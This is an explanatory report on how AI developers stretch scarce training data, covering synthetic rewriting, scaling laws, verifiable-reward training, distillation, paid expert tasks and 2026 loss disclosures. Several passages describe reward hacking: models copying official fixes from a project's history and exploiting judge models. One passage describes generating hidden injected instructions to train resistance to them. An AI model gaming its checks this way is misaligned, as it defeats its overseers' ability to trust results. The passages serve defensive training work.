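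The researchers train the rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good writing, for staying faithful to the source, and, most heavily, for text that would help the student at its current stage. To estimate how much a text would help, they train a copy of the student on a separate collection of language tasks and measure how much its loss on the rewritten text falls. A large fall suggests that the text and the tasks require similar knowledge. Whenever the student stops improving, they update the rewriter and produce another version of the whole corpus.

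The students had between 5% and 15% of the text that the balanced rule recommends. The table compares average scores on nine tests, in percent. The last column is for models that trained on as many tokens as SynPro's students, but with no repetition or rewriting.

| Student | Human text available | Repetition | SynPro | All fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
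| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 47.3 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, SynPro gets 3.4 to 5.2 times as much out of human text as repetition does. In the second row of the table, the figure is 8.6 times. A small difference in score can change these multiples a lot, because scores level off as fresh data is added. For the smallest student, going from 48 billion to 61 billion fresh tokens raised the average score by only 0.1 points.

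SynPro's lead over fresh human text also depends on the test. The largest SynPro student was 5.6 points ahead on common-sense questions and 3.4 points ahead on difficult school science, but 2.6 points behind on HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test. Practice with the format probably explains part of the lead, because much of SynPro's text consists of questions and answers and its third reward favours text related to language tasks. Yu and Xiong report that SynPro's advantage over repetition extends to predicting held-out text.

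Training the rewriter raised the share of its reformatted passages that were faithful to their sources from 35% to 96%. In the first setting in the table, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, while an untrained rewriter with the same two kinds of prompt closed 39%. But SynPro also drew on information from outside the small corpus, because OLMo 2 had already been pretrained and the model that judged faithfulness had learned from 10,000 labels by a Gemini model.

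SynPro's much higher figures are not directly comparable with the 1.48 to 1.80 times for rewriting and megadocs. Kim and colleagues compared rewriting with heavily regularised repetition and measured how well the student predicted web text, while Yu and Xiong used scores on benchmark questions.

### A scaling law that counts the cost of rewriting

Comparisons based on the number of training tokens treat rewritten text as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published a law in October 2026 that predicts the loss of a model trained partly on rewrites, along with a formula for the total cost. The law has four parts:

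L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the usual penalties for a limited model and limited training text. R is the rewritten share of the training tokens, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available.

E(R) replaces the fixed, unavoidable loss in the older law:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

E₀, the λs and the ρs are constants fitted to the measurements. As rewrites displace human text, the term with λₙ grows because the student trains on less of what rewriting removes, such as slang and typing errors, and the term with λₛ shrinks because the student trains on more of what rewriting adds, such as clear answers to questions. If both effects matter, the best share of rewrites is between 0% and 100%.

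F is the penalty for repeating human text:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

P and s are fitted constants, and F is zero if the model trains on the human text no more than once. Suppose a developer has 5 billion tokens of human text and trains a model on 30 billion tokens in total. Without rewriting, the model makes six passes over the human text and the last bracket is 5. If half the training tokens are rewrites, it makes three passes and the bracket is 2.

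The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. To produce one token, the rewriter reads about one token of the original and writes one, at two operations per parameter each time. The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source, and it leaves out the cost of training the rewriter. Relative to the cost of training the student, rewriting adds 4NᵣR/6N. For a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters and a 32% share, that is

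(4 × 1.7 × 0.32) / (6 × 3) ≈ 12%

for a 3-billion-parameter student, and

(4 × 1.7 × 0.32) / (6 × 22) ≈ 1.6%

for one with 22 billion. Rewriting with a small model therefore becomes almost free as students grow. If the rewriter has to be as large as the student, though, the sizes cancel out and the added cost is 21% at any scale.

Roberts and colleagues first tested the law with plenty of human text. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and existing rewrites of it by SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rewrites were mathematical explanations, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials. They scored the students by bits per byte on Paloma, a benchmark covering 16 sources of text.

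The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOPs. To check the prediction, the team trained four 22-billion-parameter models at the larger budget, with rewritten shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. The team had fitted the scaling law only to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the forecast held up well at more than 30 times the compute. With only four shares tested, though, the true best share could still be some way from 32%.

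The law also predicts that the best share for Paloma will level off at about 32%, close to what Kang and colleagues found with a different corpus and rewriter. For exam-style questions it levels off at 77%. For code and mathematics it reached 100% even in fairly small runs, probably because the rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on good code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu lacks and could supply some of that content.

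### Whether a student can pass its rewriter

The 22-billion-parameter student trained with 32% rewritten text predicted 10 of Paloma's 16 sources better than SmolLM2 did. SmolLM2, which rewrote the text, was trained with about ten times as much compute. The table shows bits per byte (lower is better) for five of the sources and the average for all 16.

| Source | Student, no rewrites | Student, 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
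|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| mC4 (web pages) | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| 4chan (a web forum) | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

This shows that a rewriter's ability is not a strict ceiling for its students, but the margin is small. The student trained without rewrites had already beaten SmolLM2 on six sources, so rewriting added only four more, three of them by 0.004 or less. The student trained on rewrites was also 13 times larger than its rewriter. Its average was still slightly worse than the rewriter's, but the whole deficit came from programming languages, and the two averages are almost identical without that source.

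A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is more relevant to a laboratory that has no stronger model to learn from. They limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained students with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained a rewriter with the same number of parameters on a single pass over the same text. To teach it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. Those examples totaled only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much knowledge.

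With human text alone, the students began to overfit after about three passes. At every size, the best mixture with rewrites beat the best result from repetition alone. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with a budget for three passes to 71% with a budget for 24. By the budget formula, that 71% mixture contains about 58 billion rewritten tokens and nearly five passes over the human text.

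The students also outperformed their rewriters, which is less surprising because each rewriter had seen the corpus only once. The comparison with repetition is better evidence that models can learn more from a corpus by rewriting it themselves. But repetition might have done better with different settings, since the heavily regularised models in the infinite-compute experiments improved for 8 to 16 passes. On exam-style questions, repetition was still slightly better at the two smallest budgets.

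### Where the gain comes from

A model can learn more from a rewritten version of text it has already trained on, because it hasn't necessarily learned everything in the original, and a different arrangement can make more of it learnable. A rewriter that knows only the original corpus still can't discover a new fact about the world. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which holds that processing data cannot add information about its source.

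*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. Suppose one page names the engineer who designed a bridge, and another mentions that this engineer built only in limestone. A student may memorise both facts without connecting the bridge with limestone. A rewriter given both facts can state that the bridge is limestone, and the student can then learn this directly.

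They tested the idea on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text and explained how pairs and groups of them were related, which produced 455 million tokens. After training on these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the books correctly, up from 39.5%. Training on the books themselves lowered its score to 38.2%, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than training on the explanations. Without any of this extra training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering.

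GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the same questions without the books, so the student outscored the model that wrote its training text. GPT-4 had access to the books when it wrote that text, so the student was not limited to what GPT-4 remembered. The researchers also replaced GPT-4 with a version of Llama built from the same base model as the student. The student's accuracy started lower but rose at the same rate as the amount of generated text increased, which suggests that GPT-4's superior knowledge was not the main cause of the gain.

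They also built a simple mathematical model that shows why the benefit must run out. In this model, training only memorises the connections stated in the text. If the text connects A with B, B with C, and C with D, a rewriter can add A with C, B with D, and A with D. After that there is nothing left to add. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off.

Rewriting can also help without connecting separate facts. A student trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", and a rewrite can state the reverse. New wording also makes exact sentences harder to memorise, so students can train for longer before they overfit. Kim and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where developers have long trained models on blurred copies of their training images.

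Some of the gains may also come from the rewriter's own knowledge, and most of these experiments don't rule that out. If this were the main source, stronger students would probably gain less, because they would have less to learn from the rewriter. But Kim and colleagues found that the gains grew when they made the student five times larger.

### A projection that rewriting stops helping large models

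Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and estimated how much fresh text each was worth. In their law, the total value of paraphrases approaches a ceiling as their number grows. As a multiple of the original text, the ceiling is

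R* = K × (D/N)^−1.52 × N^−1.30

where D is the number of human tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the natural logarithm of K is 30.5. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for repetition, to models with 20 human tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Most that paraphrases can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 7.4 times the original text | 8.3 times |
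| 600 million | 0.7 times | 4.0 times |
| 7 billion | 0.03 times | 1.5 times |

Qin and colleagues therefore project that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Such models are over ten times larger than any they trained, and a small error in the exponents would change the projection considerably.

Their law conflicts less with the other experiments than it first appears to. The 3-billion-parameter student with 5 billion human tokens had fewer than two tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula puts the ceiling at nearly four times the original text, so it also predicts a substantial benefit. Yu and Xiong's students had similarly little text for their size.

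Qin and colleagues' law can't explain the result for the 22-billion-parameter model. By the compute formula, the model trained on about 75 billion tokens, of which 24 billion were rewrites. It did better with those rewrites than with 24 billion fresh human tokens in their place. Under the law, a paraphrase is never worth more than fresh text, and these rewrites are worth at most about 9 billion fresh tokens.

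Much of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different tests. Qin and colleagues measured how well models predicted more text from the same corpus. Paloma includes many kinds of text rare in FineWeb-Edu, and programming languages alone accounted for a third of the average gain from rewriting. On C4, which consists of ordinary web pages, rewriting made the result very slightly worse. Rewrites may therefore help more than fresh text when the rewriter can fill gaps in the corpus, and less when the goal is to predict more of the same text.

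### What remains untested at the scale of leading models

No published experiment has shown how far rewriting would stretch the text available to a leading developer. In these fixed-text pretraining experiments, the student models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest fixed supply was 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of Llama 3's training corpus. The 22-billion-parameter model had ample human text and was trained on only about 3.4 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues call for tests with more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

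Some developers already train large models on machine-written text. Kim and colleagues cite Olmo 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples, but a model's release doesn't show how well it would have done without that text. The gains from rewriting may also depend on the quality of the original corpus. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with the DCLM dataset, rewriting still helped, but by less. Leading laboratories that have already selected their text carefully may see smaller gains too.

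If demand for text grew 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues projected, rewriting that made human text go 1.8 times as far would postpone a shortage by about eight months. Even making it go five times as far would postpone the shortage by less than two years. Rewriting would also do little to fill gaps in the subjects that human text covers, because it starts from what people have already written.

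## 2025 and 2026: Checkable tasks and paid expert work become the scarce data

A model can also learn a skill by practising it, even if nobody has written down how to do it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The model writes its own training text, while people supply the tasks and a way to check the results.

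### One problem and 16 attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* contains a general version of this problem: what is the sum of the real solutions of √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x? The obvious method, squaring both sides twice, gives an equation with four solutions, 1, −2, about 2.3 and about −1.3, which add up to 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions. Only x = 1 satisfies the original equation, so the answer is 1.

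DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times. Suppose four attempts test the solutions and answer 1, while the other 12 add up all four solutions and answer 0. A simple rule compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward, r, of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for laying out the answer in the required format.) The training program then scores each attempt against the others:

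A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. All 16 attempts squared both sides, so the increases for that step (4 × 1.73) and the decreases (12 × 0.58) cancel out. Testing the solutions appears only in the correct attempts, so it becomes more likely without anyone having to label it as the useful step.

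A correct attempt has more effect when it is rare. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it scores +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way to nearly match R1 in mathematics without any example traces. Training made 1.6 passes through about 208,000 questions. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its own steps. While attempting the general version of the equation above, a partly trained version broke off with "Wait, wait" and started again.

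A model trained to copy human solutions can at best become as good as the people who wrote them. In reinforcement learning, a checker determines which text the model learns from. If the model finds a better method than any in its examples, its answer will pass the check and the method will become more common. DeepSeek left out example reasoning traces partly because it suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit the methods the model tried.

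### On-policy distillation

A reward is only one number for a whole attempt. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and gets the wrong answer, the reward doesn't show where it went wrong. On-policy distillation, the method in which a teacher scores every token the student writes, supplies that information:

score = log q − log p

Here q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. The table shows invented scores for the equation, treating each phrase as a single token.

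| What the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Square both sides" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| "Add up all four solutions" | 60% | 5% | −2.5 |
| "Test each solution" (in another attempt) | 10% | 70% | +1.9 |

The scores are largest where the two models disagree most. The teacher only has to read the attempt once, which is much faster than writing one, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out that the method needs no checker. Training on a teacher's finished answers, by contrast, gives the student little practice at avoiding or correcting its typical mistakes, because those answers contain few of them.

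*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, gives the clearest figures on training compute. The company took an 8-billion-parameter student model already trained on a teacher model's written answers and continued its training in two different ways. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems the student solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Further training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts | GPU hours |
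|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. That doesn't include training the teacher, so only a developer that already has a better model gets the saving.

Reinforcement learning made this student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but the student did not solve any more problems in 64 attempts. Alibaba argued that distillation did widen the range of problems the student could solve, but the improvement was only one more problem on each test.

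### Merging several experts into one model

DeepSeek and Nvidia use on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills. Hugging Face explains that when a developer trains a model in one field after another, the later training tends to erode what the model learned earlier. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. More than ten of these experts then served as teachers for a single student model. This distillation entirely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had trained its previous model on a mixture of tasks.

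Nvidia did much the same in two rounds for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). For each kind of task, the table compares the student's percentage scores before and after distillation with those of the specialised teacher.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (working at a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88 |
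| GDPval (office assignments) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17 |

The student learned much less on the hardest academic questions. Nvidia says this is because the teacher had learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro traces that the student had never seen. The teacher can only score what the student writes, and the student rarely wrote anything like the solutions in those traces. With a short round of training on examples from the teacher's own training data, the student's final score on office tasks was 46.7%, compared with 35.3% without it. The same training made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

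*MOPD* (2026), a study of the method, reports better results on a smaller Qwen model, where distillation closed 91% to 95% of the gap in every field. It also found training much more stable when the teachers and the student come from the same original model. The method can still fail. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small student improved at logic puzzles, but its performance collapsed partway through training and never caught up with its teacher's.

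Laboratories also disagree about how to compare the student model with its teacher. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the token the student chose made training unstable. Nvidia found that this fuller comparison did worse on some tests, including Terminal Bench. Nvidia's teachers had often trained on different data from the student, so their probabilities may have been less reliable on text the student wrote.

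Once one model has a skill, on-policy distillation transfers it to other models with little compute. The expert models at DeepSeek and Nvidia still had to learn their skills from practice tasks, example answers or another company's model.

### Tasks wear out

For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build practice tasks for those laboratories. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model. It takes place in an environment, meaning the files, software or simulated websites the model can act on. A model might have to repair a program until its tests pass, find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, or build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel.

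Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, there is only a 28% chance that 16 attempts will include a success. At a 30% success rate, 16 attempts will almost always include both successes and failures. Several of those interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

A set of tasks therefore loses its value as models improve, because a task that one model has mastered is of little use to that model or its successors. For one of its expert programming models, Nvidia removed every problem that the model already solved in eight out of eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 or so problems raised its LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points. A web page, by contrast, can improve a model over several passes and then help train the next one.

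Models can generate some training tasks themselves. To train a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents such as case summaries or support tickets, Nvidia had one model keep rewriting a hidden instruction until another model followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. The grader checked whether the model in training had taken the forbidden action. This works because success is easy to define. A model that generates legal or medical assignments would also have to specify what counts as a good result.

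### Why reliable checkers are hard to build

Models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find the official repair in the project's later history and copy it. Nvidia deleted that history from its software tasks and blocked the commands and websites a model could use to download it again.

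Harder tasks need more accurate checkers. The imperfect checker from the discussion of model collapse, which accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, works well when a model solves most of its problems. If the model solves only 2%, the checker accepts about two correct solutions and ten wrong ones in every 100 attempts, so 84% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and the model would mostly learn to produce wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

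For mathematics, DeepSeek avoided this by using fixed rules instead of a model as the judge. But no simple rule can measure whether an essay is clear. To train R1 on everyday requests, the company trained a judge on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It used the judge's scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the judge. For DeepSeek-V4, the company replaced such judges with written marking criteria and trained the model itself to apply them. Nvidia observed that stronger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the judge, especially when the judge is smaller than they are, so it built a larger one.

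Work that passes a test may still not be good. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench.

### What laboratories pay for

When a model never succeeds at a task by itself, a person has to show it how. People also write the tasks, set the marking criteria and judge results that a program can't. AI labs therefore hire professionals, usually through companies such as Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

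Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of large AI models, and about two thirds of the revenue went to the specialists. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article about a July report in The Information, which was based on a financial document.

Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, which would pay for about 4 million hours of work at an average of $100 an hour. If the specialists had spent all that time writing, at 1,000 words an hour, they would have produced about 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.04% of Llama 3's pretraining corpus. That would be very expensive text, but developers pay for the work because a specialist's grading scheme or worked example can shape thousands of a model's attempts.

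Barber and Denain give prices for the tasks themselves. Most of the figures come from people who sell the tasks, but a researcher at a newer laboratory confirmed the price range for single tasks.

| What a laboratory buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
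| A supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| The exclusive right to a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. OpenAI's figure includes experts, so the two aren't directly comparable, and neither shows what the companies eventually spent.

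These sums are still small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). $1 billion would cover about three weeks of that spending. Mercor's income from all model developers in the same six months was about 6% of Anthropic's total. If laboratories could buy unlimited good tasks at these prices, they would presumably buy far more.

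The difficulty is quality control. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another person worried that contractors would have a language model do the work, and the laboratory would pay expert rates for synthetic data. Many copied websites have too many bugs to be useful for training.

Mercor has begun to sell training environments for AI agents as well as expert work. In July, Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reported that Mercor had bought Deeptune, which builds them. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). So at least some of China's leading developers pay for human work on a large scale,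 whatever they have also gained from copying rivals' models.

### How far practice carries over to other tasks

The number of tasks a developer needs depends on how much training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on others. If training on mathematics also improved legal work, tasks from a few fields with reliable checks might be enough. Otherwise, developers would have to build tasks for every profession.

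R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, programming and logic, and it also did well on graduate-level science questions. Those subjects are fairly similar, since science problems often require the same careful calculation as mathematics. But R1-Zero remained weak at writing and answering general questions.

Nvidia found a broader effect in its general reasoning expert. It first taught the expert mathematics, programming and science from example traces, then used reinforcement learning only on other subjects, such as the humanities and sociology. The expert improved in every field, including those left out of the reinforcement learning. Nvidia doesn't report this gain separately from the gain due to the earlier training. Nemotron 3 Ultra also outperformed its teacher on Terminal Bench, particularly on data-science tasks, and Nvidia suggests that the model had learned something useful from office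 work. That is possible, but the model had several teachers and could also have gained from another programming expert.

One founder whose company builds tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand has moved towards tasks in programming and office software. This suggests that laboratories don't expect mathematics to teach a model office tasks such as filing an expense report, though they may simply be buying practice in the work their customers pay for.

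Reed argues that models become good mainly at what they practise, but in most occupations the written record consists of advice and commentary rather than the work itself. Programming is unusual because the code that programmers write is the work. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, referring to the site where programmers share code and to a round of investment in a young company. Forethought would call this a shortage of coverage. A model that learned a thousand times faster from each example would still lack examples of the work.

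Beren Millidge disagrees that transfer is so limited. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge said that reinforcement learning already leads to some generalisation. But Millidge also said progress might stall if models become excellent at everything people put into an environment and still fail outside it.

The evidence best supports a view between these positions. General habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, seem to carry over between fields, but knowledge of how a particular job works probably doesn't, because a model cannot infer a tax office's rules or a client's preferences from practising mathematics. Nobody in these sources has tested this directly by training identical models on different sets of tasks and measuring each model on the sets it wasn't trained on.

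### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks developers should rely much less on data prepared by people or models. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it as it acts. On this view, a model that copies another model's text can learn only that model's approximation and has no way to discover which parts are wrong.

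This is a good objection to imitation, because more of the teacher's answers could not have corrected a mistake in Alpaca that the teacher always made. It applies much less to R1-Zero, which produced its own text but learned from a checker's tests of the results. In reinforcement learning, acting, seeing the outcome and adjusting counts as experience. In mathematics the check is also exact, because 1 satisfies the equation and 2.3 doesn't, whatever any model predicts.

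The objection is stronger for simulated workplaces. Invented colleagues in a copy of Slack can respond only in ways the builders allowed for. Reed similarly argues that nobody in a market knows what customers want until someone offers them something. A model could practise selling to simulated customers for years and learn only the assumptions behind the simulation. Deployment could provide better data, but companies would have to share it, and many results, such as whether a business plan worked, take months or years to arrive.

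Sutton also objects to dividing an agent's life into a period of training and a period of use: "All learning is continual." Training on checked attempts doesn't resolve this objection, because developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. Further training can make a model forget earlier skills. Hugging Face describes a partial remedy from the AI company Thinking Machines, which fine-tuned a model on new material and then used the version from before the fine-tuning as its teacher. The model recovered the behaviour it had lost and kept the new knowledge. Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable" and favours a different method, in which the network keeps learning while it is in use.

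## 2026: What measurements of leading models say about data as a limit

Most of the experiments described so far used fairly small models, because the companies with the largest ones rarely reveal their pretraining results. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own twelve days later. If a shortage of text had halted progress in pretraining, the losses would have stopped falling.

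### How far OpenAI's loss has fallen

OpenAI's figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. To show how quickly the loss was changing, he published measurements that companies normally keep secret.

OpenAI measured its base models' log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Step-by-step reasoning does not lower this loss, so it reflects pretraining alone. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, or 48%,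 as 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came within a single year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from about 0.9 in February to roughly 0.78 by mid-November, around the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The same improvement would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

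For a long time, the measurements largely fit Ilya Sutskever's "peak data" talk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. But OpenAI could still improve pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, reached a clearly lower loss than models released around the same time. The company may have preferred smaller base models because they are cheaper to run and to train with reinforcement learning. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss began to fall quickly, even though nobody had found a new source of text as large as the internet.

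Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the figures as confirming that pretraining had kept working and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning. The evidence supports that reading for OpenAI, though the exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sharp bend might be an artefact of the measurement.

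A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, which tends to make tokens longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, tokens only 3% longer would hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Progress from 2023 to 2025 would then look slower than it was. But a tokenizer change could hardly explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had gone back to shorter tokens.

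Anthropic's data makes it less likely that measurement error is the whole explanation. The company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), includes a loss curve for the Claude models that also falls over time. Its author is Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall.

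### Why the loss doesn't reveal how much data contributed

A developer can lower the loss with a larger model, more text, better text or a better design. OpenAI's chart plots the loss against time, so it doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead. That would show how much of the improvement came from using more compute, but the rest could still come from better data or better methods.

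The choice of test makes the fall in OpenAI's loss harder to interpret, because adding code to the training mixture lowers the loss on code far more than the loss on other text. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, a training mixture with 32% rewritten text cut the 22-billion-parameter student's loss on programming languages by 37%, but its average loss on 16 kinds of text by only 7%. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mixture as a dull decision that can still produce gains. Part of the fall in OpenAI's loss may therefore come from a different selection of data, and the loss on other text may have fallen less.

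Anthropic has disclosed something about compute. People tend to overestimate how much it uses, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in a post described by 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each. By the balanced rule, a run of that size needs

D = √(10²⁶ / 0.3) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

which is well below the 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues thought usable. To go through all 100 trillion within that budget, the model could have only

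N = 10²⁶ / (6 × 100 trillion) ≈ 170 billion parameters

or about 600 tokens per parameter, 30 times the balanced ratio. Anthropic may overtrain its models that heavily, since cheap models are valuable. If it doesn't, these models did not come close to exhausting the public web. Their compute was also less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so they can't have improved mainly by consuming ever more text.

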